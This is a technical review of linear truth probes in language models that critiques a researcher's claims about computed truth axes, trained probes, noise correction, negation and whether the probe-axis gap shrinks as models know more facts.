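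He describes OLMo as a model that knows few facts but knows them well. The gate does not establish this, because it selects relations by the AUC of the axis, not by whether the model can produce the facts. A relation can fail the gate because the model does not know the facts, but also because the information is at another layer or spread over several directions. Part of the rise in reliability also follows from selecting by AUC. If an axis separates new pairs well, the sample estimated it well, so another sample will tend to give a similar axis.

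An AUC threshold of 0.6 is low for selecting relations that a model knows well. By the formula for the required share, that score is possible when only 11% of the facts in a relation are readable. Chance is a smaller problem, because with 60 held-out pairs an uninformative axis would exceed 0.6 only about 3% of the time.

Vicidomini's figures give limited support to his claim that the number of relations passing the gate orders the models by how much they know. Across the 14 models, this number correlates at 0.86 with the AUC of the model's overall axis, but at only 0.44 with its know-rate. Granite-1B has the lowest know-rate, at 26%, yet 17 of its relations passed, four more than for OLMo, which has a know-rate of 33%. Phi-2 has one of the higher know-rates, at 37.5%, but only 19 of its relations passed.

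A gate based on behaviour would avoid the circularity and follow Vicidomini's advice to check what a model can do before studying its geometry. His 200 prompts include only about six per relation, too few to classify relations reliably. Testing recall on the 60 facts he used for each axis would take 1,980 short completions per model, and would show directly whether the relations with poor axes are the ones the model doesn't know.

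## Why a trained probe beats a single computed axis

On the CounterFact pairs, Vicidomini's trained probe beat his axis at the same layer, so the activations contained information about truth that the axis did not capture. He thinks such gaps arise because truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less. A simpler explanation is that training adjusts the probe to reduce the effect of noise, while the axis is computed without accounting for it.

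### Two ways to compute an axis

The most common axis is the difference between two averages. Marks and Tegmark average the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, then subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

With minimal pairs, the computed axis equals the average of the differences within pairs, $d_i = h_{\text{true},i} - h_{\text{false},i}$. Computing it requires knowing which sentence in each pair is true.

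Vicidomini's axis is the leading singular vector of the pair differences. It is the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

Swapping the two sentences in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and squaring removes the minus sign. This proves his lemma that the axis is the same whichever sentence in each pair counts as true. The method needs labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true". It works without labels only in a narrow sense, since somebody who knew the facts had to write the pairs.

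The two axes can be very different. Suppose four pairs have the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0), and it ranks the true sentence higher in every pair. The singular vector is (0, 1), because the differences are largest in the second coordinate, but it ranks the true sentence higher in only two of the four pairs. In general, with $C$ for the covariance of the pair differences around their average,

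$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = \Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top + C$$

The singular vector is the leading direction of this total. It is close to the mean difference if the pairs mostly differ in the same way, but large inconsistent differences can turn it away from the mean difference. Some of the gap between Vicidomini's probe and his axis may therefore come from using the singular vector. Computing the singular vector and the mean difference on the same pairs would show how much.

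Pairs with long difference vectors count for more in the sum, so he checked whether they were skewing the axis. When he recomputed it in four models with every difference scaled to the same length, its direction barely changed, and the AUC changed by at most 0.016.

### How noise favours the probe

A direction separates true from false statements well if their average scores are far apart relative to the variation among statements with the same label. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records that variation for each coordinate, and also how the coordinates vary together. The separation along a direction $w$ is

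$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

If the scores for each label are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUC compares the scores of two statements, and both scores vary.

Among directions of a given length, $\Delta\mu$ makes the top of the fraction as large as possible but ignores the bottom. Linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, maximises the whole fraction. The solution is

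$$w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

which gives less weight to noisy coordinates. For example, let $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$, so that truth shifts both coordinates equally, and let the variances within each label be 4 and 0.25, with no correlation.

| Direction | Weights | Difference in average score | Standard deviation | $d'$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
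| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Discriminant | (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The mean difference scores only 0.75 because it gives the noisy first coordinate as much weight as the second. Most of the improvement to 0.93 comes from giving that coordinate almost no weight.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ if the activations for each label are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$. Real probes only approximate this direction because they are trained on far fewer statements than the activations have coordinates.

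A coordinate that contains no information about truth can also be useful for removing noise from another coordinate. Suppose one coordinate is the sum of a truth signal and a topic signal, and another contains only the topic signal. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the truth signal. A trained probe can learn to do this, but the mean difference gives the second coordinate no weight, because its average is the same for true and false statements.

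Topic is probably a large source of noise in Vicidomini's test. Subtracting the two activations in a minimal pair cancels most of what they share, so he computes his axis from data in which topic hardly varies. But AUC also compares statements from different pairs, where differences in topic affect the scores. The probe is trained on single activations, so it can learn to discount topic. Measuring how often the axis and the probe each rank the true statement above its partner would test this explanation. If they do about equally well, the gap in AUC comes mainly from comparisons across topics.

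Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much a correction for noise can matter. They studied three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using Yelp reviews for sentiment and TruthfulQA for truth. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and it includes true and false answers. The researchers computed a range of directions from the formula

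$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 2.125, gives an AUC of 0.86, between the two extremes.

In the real models, the best directions had a $\lambda$ near the average variance and scored 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Every direction in the range uses the same $\Delta\mu$, so correcting for noise was enough to produce this gap.

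The correction can reduce accuracy if the test statements have different noise, so Marks and Tegmark apply it only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset. In *Truth is Universal*, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate on unfamiliar topics, compared with 92.2% for the mean difference. The paper then tests the same methods on role-play answers by Llama-3-8B, such as an estate agent's reply to a buyer who asks about pests in a house with termites. On 104 clear lies and honest answers, the mean difference was right 90.5% of the time and logistic regression 79%.

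### Three results for one model

Vicidomini compared the singular-vector axis and the probe on three sets of facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Facts | Pairs | Axis AUC | Probe AUC | Gap | Axis $d'$ as a share of probe $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model reproduces | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 | 67% |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 77% |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 | 35% |

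(The last column is an original calculation from his AUCs, using the formula above.)

The gap grows from 0.051 to 0.062 on CounterFact, where the model knows fewer of the facts. He thinks a model concentrates the truth of a known fact along one direction, while the signal for an unknown fact is weaker and spread over many. He attributes this to superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The gap rises to 0.203 on the mixed set, which he attributes to using one direction for very different kinds of statement.

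The evidence for the first effect is weak. The gaps differ by only 0.011, which is half the sampling error of a single AUC from 250 pairs. The error for 45 pairs is probably larger, though measuring the axis and probe on the same statements should reduce the error in the gap. AUC gaps are hard to compare between easy and hard facts, because differences shrink as AUC approaches its maximum of 1. Measured by $d'$, the axis achieves a smaller share of the probe's separation on the common facts than on CounterFact, which is the opposite of what he suggests. But this isn't evidence for the reverse effect either, because the scores may not be normally distributed, and a probe AUC of 0.98 instead of 0.989 would raise the share on the common facts from 67% to 75%. The first two rows are too similar to support a claim about knowledge, so that claim needs the comparison across 14 models.

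The second effect is much larger and persists on both scales. The mixed set shows that this axis works poorly for reading varied statements, but not that one direction is insufficient.

### Why the gap does not count dimensions

Like the computed axis, a linear probe is a single direction, because its score is one weighted sum. Its 0.841 on the mixed set therefore means that one direction is enough to classify those statements fairly well. The full probe can combine directions, as Vicidomini writes, but any weighted combination of directions is itself a single direction.

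A gap between the mean difference and the best direction can exist even when truth has only one dimension. In the two-coordinate example, the true and false statements differ by a shift along a single line, and the gap is 0.18. Adding a second dimension doesn't always produce a gap. Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate for facts about geography and the second for facts about music, by the same amount and with equal noise in both. The mean difference then points along (1, 1), which is also the best direction for a linear probe on the two groups together.

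Another of Vicidomini's measurements supports noise as the explanation. At the layer where Qwen2.5-1.5B's whole-activation axis worked best, he computed a second axis from attention's update alone. This attention axis scored 0.845 on CounterFact, compared with 0.792 for the whole-activation axis and 0.854 for the trained probe. The model and the facts were the same, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the whole-activation axis scored lower. The attention axis scored higher than the whole-activation axis in all 14 models, and higher than the trained probe in eight.

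A plausible reason is that the whole activation also contains everything earlier layers added, much of it unrelated to truth. Or attention's update may have a stronger signal from the answer word. Either way, a single direction computed from the right part of the activation can capture most of what the probe finds on these facts.

The similarity between an axis and a probe is easier to interpret as a correlation between their scores than as an angle. Since $\Delta\mu = \Sigma w^*$, the top of the formula for $d'(w)$ is the covariance between the scores along $w$ and $w^*$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

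$$\frac{d'(w)}{d'(w^*)} = \text{corr}(w \cdot h,\; w^* \cdot h)$$

where the correlation is among statements with the same label. In the two-coordinate example it is 0.47. If Vicidomini's probe were the best possible, the 35% for the mixed set would mean that its scores and the axis's had a correlation of only 0.35 there. That would be a large disagreement between two directions, but would still reveal nothing about the number of dimensions.

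### Tests that could count them

A common approach is to give a probe only a few dimensions of the activations and measure how its score improves as more are added. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does this for deception in four chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A probe on the first component gets an AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, a probe on the first 20 gets at least 0.98, and a probe on the full activation gets at least 0.999. The paper concludes that the deception signal has many dimensions.

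A probe's score can rise as principal components are added even when the labels differ along only one line, because the first component may just be the noisiest direction. In the two-coordinate example, where the labels do differ along only one line, the first component lies within 4 degrees of the first coordinate and gives an AUC of 0.65, while both components together give 0.93. The result for deception shows that 20 high-variance dimensions contain nearly all the information a linear probe can use, but one direction within them could be enough.

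*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to choose the dimensions. In 11 models, the score for separating correct from incorrect answers peaked with 2 to 8 dimensions and then fell. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. This is good evidence against a signal spread thinly over dozens of directions, since adding dimensions should then help. But it doesn't mean that 2 to 8 dimensions represent truth, because the second and later ones can help by correcting for noise. Within these few dimensions, assigning each answer to the nearer of two averages, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, did about as well as a trained probe. That rule's boundary is flat, so it too depends on only one direction.

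Another test is to delete a direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that limits how much this can reveal. If the average activation is the same for both labels, a linear probe can't use the activations to lower the usual training losses. Deleting the direction of the mean difference makes the averages equal, so for any single dataset with two labels, deleting one direction is enough to prevent a new probe from doing this. Deleting the trained probe's direction instead can leave a difference between the averages. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe would still score 0.63, and a researcher could mistake this for a second dimension of truth.

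Subspaces of growing rank are more informative if the researcher first removes the noise, for example by averaging many statements of each kind and counting the directions in which those averages differ. This requires several kinds of statement, because one kind gives only one mean difference.

Nonlinear probes can detect patterns that no single direction captures. Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence contains "not", and another records whether its subject and answer are associated, as Paris and France are. The sentence is true if exactly one of these is the case. No weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the true sentences from the false ones, but a small neural network could. If a nonlinear probe clearly beats a linear one on held-out facts, more than one dimension probably matters.

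Nonlinear classifiers rarely beat linear probes. Cho and colleagues tried several on nine models, and all scored within 0.02 of the linear probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), a neural network did worse than the best linear probes. These results suggest that one direction is enough to read the kinds of statement tested. The signal could still lie in several dimensions, since one direction can read such a signal, as in the example of geography and music.

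### Negation

The best evidence for a second dimension comes from negated statements. For *Truth is Universal*, the researchers took statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and made a negated version of each. They describe an activation with the equation

$$h \approx \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but among negated ones it points the opposite way, towards the false statements. An axis fitted only to affirmative statements is therefore $t_G + t_P$, and one fitted only to negated statements is $t_G - t_P$.

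This study averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each topic before looking for principal components, which is a more informative way to count dimensions. One component accounted for about 60% of the variation when the statements were all affirmative. When negated statements were included, two components stood out, and they matched the estimated $t_G$ and $t_P$ almost exactly. Adding statements with "and" or "or", and statements in German, did not produce a clear third component. The researchers still describe two dimensions as a minimum, because other kinds of statements might add more.

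Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show how much the second direction matters. An axis fitted to affirmative facts scored 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated statements, so the model's activations did encode whether those statements were true.

The affirmative and negated axes had a cosine of −0.415, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). If the two axes are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. In this model, the part of truth's average effect on the activations that depends on negation is therefore larger than the part shared by affirmative and negated sentences. A single well-chosen direction can still separate true from false sentences of both kinds.

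Mixing affirmative and negated pairs makes the two computed axes nearly perpendicular. The mean difference averages $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, which leaves $t_G$. The singular vector doesn't depend on the signs of the pair differences, so it lies close to the longer component, here $t_P$. When Vicidomini computed it on mixed pairs, its cosine was 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. He presents this as a way to find the polarity direction without labelling the negated sentences, and it works well for that. The result also shows that the singular vector can be a poor truth axis when statements vary in polarity.

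Marks and Tegmark suggest that the polarity-sensitive direction might represent whether the city and country in a statement are closely associated, which "not" does not change. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for city statements and their negations point in opposite directions. They become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. A model could produce this pattern by representing association first and the truth of the whole sentence only later. An axis computed from affirmative statements alone may therefore detect association as well as truth, and Vicidomini's CounterFact pairs are all affirmative.

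The problem seems to be smaller in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about the same six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic for Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on four topics for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low standard. Still, the type of probe made almost no difference for the more capable models, so the trend probably reflects the models rather than the choice of probe.

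### Different axes for different kinds of fact

Truth axes also vary with the subject matter. Among the CounterFact relations, Vicidomini found that the axis for continents pointed partly against the axes for languages. An axis fitted to a mixture of groups can closely match the axis of just one. In an early analysis of eight relations, which used sentences without a full stop, the overall axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the continent axis alone. He explains that the group with the largest and most consistent pair differences dominates the fit. Something similar may have happened when he mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA.

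The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a negative cosine between two axes may only mean that one of them needs flipping. Vicidomini therefore looked at the axes three at a time. Flipping one axis changes the sign of two of the three cosines, so the sign of their product stays the same. If the product is negative, no choice of signs can make all three cosines positive. Across his 14 models, between 1.7% and 30.5% of triples had a negative product, so flipping axes cannot remove all of the disagreement between them.

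But the axes may differ because of the words in the pairs, not because of truth. Suppose that most pairs about mother tongues contain "French", as the true answer in half of them and the false answer in the other half. The word's effect cancels out in the mean difference, but the singular vector depends on squared differences, which add up regardless of sign. It could therefore point along a "French" direction that is useless for judging truth. Comparing mean-difference axes across relations, with balanced answers, would be a better test.

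*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes trained on different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred well only when their directions were similar. The paper calls the directions nearly perpendicular, which is too strong for many values below 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.4 would be a considerable similarity.

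Cosines between probe weights are also unreliable because the weights depend on noise. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference and the discriminant have a cosine of 0.75, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.47 within each label. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a cosine that takes the covariance into account, which predicted transfer between kinds of truth very well. The formula for $d'$ implies roughly this result if the probes are close to optimal and the noise is similar for each kind of truth.

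Training on more varied statements can also make up for poor transfer. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, the AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Probes trained on several datasets together scored 0.73 to 0.91 on chat models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Statements that are neither true nor false may add another dimension. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one direction to pick out true statements and another to pick out false ones, with statements about invented things as a third class. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the two directions would have an effective rank of 1. The directions from the researchers' best probe had an effective rank of 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. But the extra dimension might only represent unfamiliar words.

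### Reading and steering

Researchers also use directions to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The best direction for steering is often not the best one for reading information from activations. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to activations over false statements about Spanish words, then measured how far the model moved towards calling the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statements like true ones. With directions learned from city statements and their negations, the mean difference scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.33. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

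The two-coordinate example suggests why. Adding (1, 1) turns the average false activation into the average true one. Adding the discriminant, (0.25, 4), hardly changes the first coordinate, because the discriminant gives noisy coordinates less weight. But truth shifts both coordinates equally, and later layers may rely on the first.

In all six combinations of model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that, across 50 concepts, models' outputs were more sensitive to mean differences than to probe directions. When they limited probes to directions that strongly affect the output, steering improved considerably and the probes became only slightly worse at detecting the concepts.

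Even if a signal can be read from a model's activations, steering along a direction for that signal may not change the model's behaviour. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, could partly predict from activations which kind of failure led to a model's wrong answer to a medical question. But none of 29 ways of steering the model, including some based on mean differences, reliably improved its answers.

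In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe's direction into smaller features. Only about one in eight of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing these shared features changed the model's answers more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

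## Whether the gap narrows as a model knows more

Vicidomini's claim that the probe–axis gap depends on knowledge rests mostly on his comparison of 14 models, because his tests on three sets of facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B could not establish it. He reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as the know-rate rises, though some families have larger gaps than others. In an earlier version, he wrote that the gap tracks knowledge every time, but he withdrew that wording after finding that one row of his table came from a different mix of datasets.

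The argument assumes that the know-rate measures how much a model knows, that the gap measures how widely the model spreads its information about truth, and that the gap shrinks within a model family as the know-rate rises. The know-rate is a rough measure because it uses one greedy completion per fact. The gap is a worse measure because noise can produce a gap even when the model represents truth in only one dimension. If both measures are good enough, Vicidomini's own figures can test the third assumption.

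### The 14 models

| Model | Know-rate | Gap | Axis $d'$ as a share of probe $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5% | 0.057 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 31.5% | 0.058 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 0.062 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 0.051 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 39.5% | 0.039 | 85% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31.0% | 0.083 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.0% | 0.141 | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.5% | 0.118 | 61% |
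| Gemma-2-2B-it | 34.5% | 0.007 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.5% | 0.098 | 66% |
| Granite-1B | 26.0% | 0.144 | 48% |
| Granite-3B | 34.0% | 0.150 | 49% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.0% | 0.028 | 80% |
| Phi-2 | 37.5% | 0.065 | 72% |

The last column and the correlations that follow were calculated for this report from his figures. The column is included because AUC gaps shrink as AUC nears its maximum of 1. If Vicidomini is right, models with higher know-rates should have smaller gaps and larger shares.

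Across all 14 models, the correlation between know-rate and gap is −0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.58 to 0.48. This is no evidence of a relationship, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Vicidomini would object that typical gaps differ between model families, so comparing models within a family is a fairer test of his view.

The five Qwen models give some support to the claim that the gap narrows as a model knows more. The correlation between know-rate and gap is −0.79, but with five models a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Without the chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the correlation weakens to −0.62. The gap also rises from 0.057 to 0.062 between the 0.5B and 1.5B models before it falls. The last column supports the claim better, with a correlation of 0.94 and only one adjacent pair out of order. The best evidence comes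 from the three 3B models, which have the same number of layers and the same width. Their gaps fall from 0.058 to 0.051 to 0.039 as the know-rate rises.

The two Llama-3.2 models also fit the trend, with the gap falling from 0.141 to 0.118 as the know-rate rises. But Vicidomini counts TinyLlama in the Llama family elsewhere in his analysis, and it has the lowest know-rate of the three and the smallest gap. In the Granite pair, the know-rate rises by 8 points and the gap rises slightly. The gap also widens as the know-rate rises in the Gemma pair. OLMo-2 and Phi-2 are the only models from their families in the table, so they can't be used to test for a trend within families.

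Of the 15 possible pairs of models from the same family, the model with the higher know-rate has the smaller gap in 8 and the larger gap in 7. After subtracting each family's average from its know-rates and gaps, the correlation between the two is 0.10, or −0.17 without TinyLlama. His claim that the gap narrows within each family as the know-rate rises is wrong as worded. A narrower claim about Qwen2.5 might be right.

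### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Vicidomini's standard error of about 0.022 is for one AUC, and he gives none for the gap. If the errors of the axis and the probe have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the gap has a standard error of

$$0.022 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.014$$

and the difference between two models' gaps has one of about 0.020.

By that standard, the range of the Qwen gaps and the fall between the Llama-3.2 models, both 0.023, are barely more than one standard error, and the Granite difference of 0.006 is well below one. Only two differences within a family are clearly larger than the noise, 0.091 between the Gemma models and 0.058 between TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B, and both go against the claim.

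The know-rates are also noisy, at about 3.3 percentage points each, while their standard deviation across the 14 models is only 4.5 points. Noise that large would weaken the measured correlation if there were a real relationship, but it can't explain the absence of a strong one. Correcting for noise in both measures would only move the correlation from −0.07 to about −0.11. A larger sample of models could give a different answer.

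The Gemma pair is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its know-rates differ by only two prompts out of 200. It is better evidence that the gap can nearly disappear without any noticeable change in what the model can produce. Chat training raised the axis's AUC from 0.777 to 0.876 but left the probe's almost unchanged (0.875 before, 0.883 after).

### What else differs between models

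The models differ in more than instruction tuning. Activation width ranges from 896 coordinates in the smallest Qwen model to 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the probes fit very different numbers of weights to the same 400 statements. The chosen layer is about a third of the way through one model and nearly two thirds of the way through another. Tokenisers and completion styles also vary, and both affect the know-rate.

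Further training can change a probe's score without changing the know-rate. In the toy model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, memorisation was complete within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Between those points, a linear probe would have failed even though the model had memorised every fact. Two real models with the same know-rate could likewise be at different stages of developing a truth signal.

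Wording can change the gap while the facts stay the same. Mishra and colleagues compared logistic regression with the mean difference on their medical questions and found that the two performed about equally in most styles. On telegraphic clinical notes, the mean difference was better in all four models, by an average of 0.070, which makes the gap negative. They had fitted both on textbook prose, so this is a result about transfer, but better knowledge of the facts in note form seems an unlikely explanation for it.

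The best independent evidence for Vicidomini's view comes from Bao and colleagues, who compared four types of probe, including the mean difference, and found that the type hardly mattered in the more capable Llama models. They measured how well the probes transferred to negated statements about simple facts, most of which the weaker models probably knew too. Better handling of "not" is therefore a more natural explanation for the smaller gap than greater knowledge.

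### Why comparing models is a weak test

Comparing models only indirectly tests Vicidomini's claim about known and unknown facts, because every model in the table knows some of the facts and not others. The know-rates of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B differ by 13 prompts out of 200.

The 6.5-point rise in the know-rate is too small to explain the 0.023 fall in the gap. A model's overall gap is roughly the average of its gaps on known and unknown facts, weighted by the share of each. For the rise to lower that average by 0.023, the gap on unknown facts would have to exceed the gap on known facts by about 0.35. Even if the gap on known facts were zero and the axis were at chance on unknown ones, the probe would need an AUC of 0.85 on facts that the model can't produce. Something else about the two Llama models must account for most of the difference.

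The gap can also change with the know-rate when nothing about the representation of known facts changes. Suppose the axis and probe always score 0.938 and 0.989 on known facts, as they did on Vicidomini's common facts, and that scores for unknown facts are pure noise centred midway between true and false. Suppose too that all scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Comparisons between two known facts then contribute a gap of 0.051. Comparisons between a known fact and an unknown one contribute 0.095, because the scores are only half as far apart and the AUC is further from its maximum. Comparisons between two unknown facts contribute nothing. For a share $k$ of known facts,

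$$\text{gap}(k) = 0.051\,k^2 + 0.095 \times 2k(1-k)$$

The gap is zero when the model knows none of the facts, because the axis and the probe are then both at chance. It rises to a peak of 0.065 when the model knows about two thirds of the facts, then falls to 0.051 when the model knows them all. Over the range of know-rates in the table, the gap rises from 0.040 to 0.056.

The assumptions are crude, and the real probes score above the ceilings that such know-rates imply. Still, the calculation makes it hard to interpret a rise or fall in the gap as a change in the number of dimensions. It also gives Vicidomini a little support, because if the gap should rise with knowledge by default, the slight fall among the Qwen models needs more explaining.

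### Sorting the facts within one model

A better test would use a single model and sort the facts by how well it knows them. Width, tokeniser and training would then be the same for every fact. The researcher would measure recall with repeated prompts, as SliCK does, then group the facts by whether the model produces them almost always, sometimes or never.

Popularity is not a good shortcut for this sorting. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a city's population didn't predict fine-tuned models' AUCs, and most measures of a question's difficulty predicted them only modestly.

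Every group needs the same number of pairs from each relation. Otherwise the known group might be mostly facts about continents and the unknown group mostly facts about mother tongues, and any difference in the gap could come from the subject matter. The groups also have to be the same size, because a trained probe usually gains more from extra statements than an axis does. Each fact, known or unknown, needs both its true and its false sentence, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on facts that the model probably knew.

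The researcher would choose one layer using separate facts, fit an axis and a probe within each group, and test each of them on held-out facts from every group. A poor score within the unknown group may occur because the signal is weak there or because noisy training statements produced a bad axis. Testing the known group's axis on the unknown group avoids the second problem.

A bootstrap over facts would supply the missing error bars. Each of perhaps 1,000 rounds draws facts at random with replacement, keeps each pair together, refits everything and recalculates the gaps. The researcher has to assign facts to folds before resampling, or copies of the same fact could end up in both the training and test data.

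Smaller differences take more pairs to detect. Under the same guess about correlated errors, a difference of 0.05 between two groups' gaps would equal two standard errors with about 160 pairs in each group. The difference of 0.011 that Vicidomini found between common facts and CounterFact would need about 3,200 pairs in each group.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| On facts the model never produces, the probe stays well above chance and the gap is wider | The axis misses more of the signal on unknown facts, as Vicidomini claims |
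| On those facts, the axis and the probe are both near 0.5 | The model has no linearly readable information about them, so there is no signal to be spread out |
| The gap is about the same in every group | Differences between models come from something other than knowledge |
| The axis from known facts does as well on unknown facts as their own axis does | The direction is the same and the signal is weaker |
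| The axis from known facts fails on unknown facts but their own axis works | The model uses a different direction for them |

A wider gap on unknown facts would not show that the model represents truth in more dimensions for those facts. A researcher could check by adding an axis that corrects for noise. If that axis closes the gap, extra truth dimensions aren't needed to explain it.

### Studies that come close

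None of the studies covered here has run this test in full, but *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does something close to the required sorting. It uses OLMo 2 chat models, whose training data is public, to compare frequently mentioned entities with entities that appear exactly once. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time about the frequent entities and 53.6% of the time about the rare ones. Its linear-probe score was nearly the same for both groups, at 82.3 for the frequent entities and 84.3 for the rare ones.

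A small neural network trained on the same model's activations scored 90.8 on the frequent entities and 75.7 on the rare ones, whereas those linear scores, taken alone, suggest that a linear probe reads rare facts as easily as common ones. The linear score is an average over correct answers instead of an AUC, which may partly explain the disagreement. Ye and colleagues did not fit an axis, so their results have no gap to compare.

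In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated a model's wrong answers into those that depended strongly on the subject, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, and those that did not, such as a guess about someone the model had barely heard of. They measured this dependence by blocking attention from the subject and seeing how much the model's output changed. They then trained a separate probe to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using equal groups of 1,000 examples and five random splits.

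For LLaMA-3-8B, the probe on the final token separated correct answers from guesses with an AUC of 0.93, and from errors based on an association with an AUC of 0.69. It did better on the guesses, even though the model knew less there, because the correct answers were mostly about well-known subjects and the guesses mostly about obscure ones. Wikipedia page views alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.87. A within-model test that compared true statements about known facts with false statements about unknown facts would have the same problem, so each group of facts, known and unknown, needs both true and false statements.

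The best support for the general idea behind Vicidomini's claim comes from work on reading a fact's value. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) fitted linear maps from a subject to its answer for 24 relations. It scored each map by how often an edit based on it could switch the model's answer to a chosen alternative. Relations that appeared more often in training tended to have a simpler linear form. In OLMo-7B, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in training, and 0.74 with the model's accuracy when the prompt included five solved examples.

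In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. A model can evidently know a set of facts well without storing them in linear form. The maps also differ from a truth axis in that they produce an answer instead of classifying one as true or false.

Merullo and colleagues also tested eight checkpoints of the OLMo models saved during training. The truth experiment could similarly follow one model through training, so that its know-rate rose while its width and tokeniser stayed fixed. The delay in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the truth signal might not develop at the same pace as the know-rate.

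A less demanding test could start from Vicidomini's axes for 33 relations in 14 models. Training a probe on the same 60 pairs per relation and measuring recall on the same facts would give 462 gaps, each with its own know-rate. Individual gaps would be very noisy with so few pairs, but subtracting each model's average and each relation's average would remove most of what makes the present table hard to interpret. The remaining variation could indicate whether a model has a smaller gap on the relations it knows unusually well.

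## When a probe reads a fact that the model does not state

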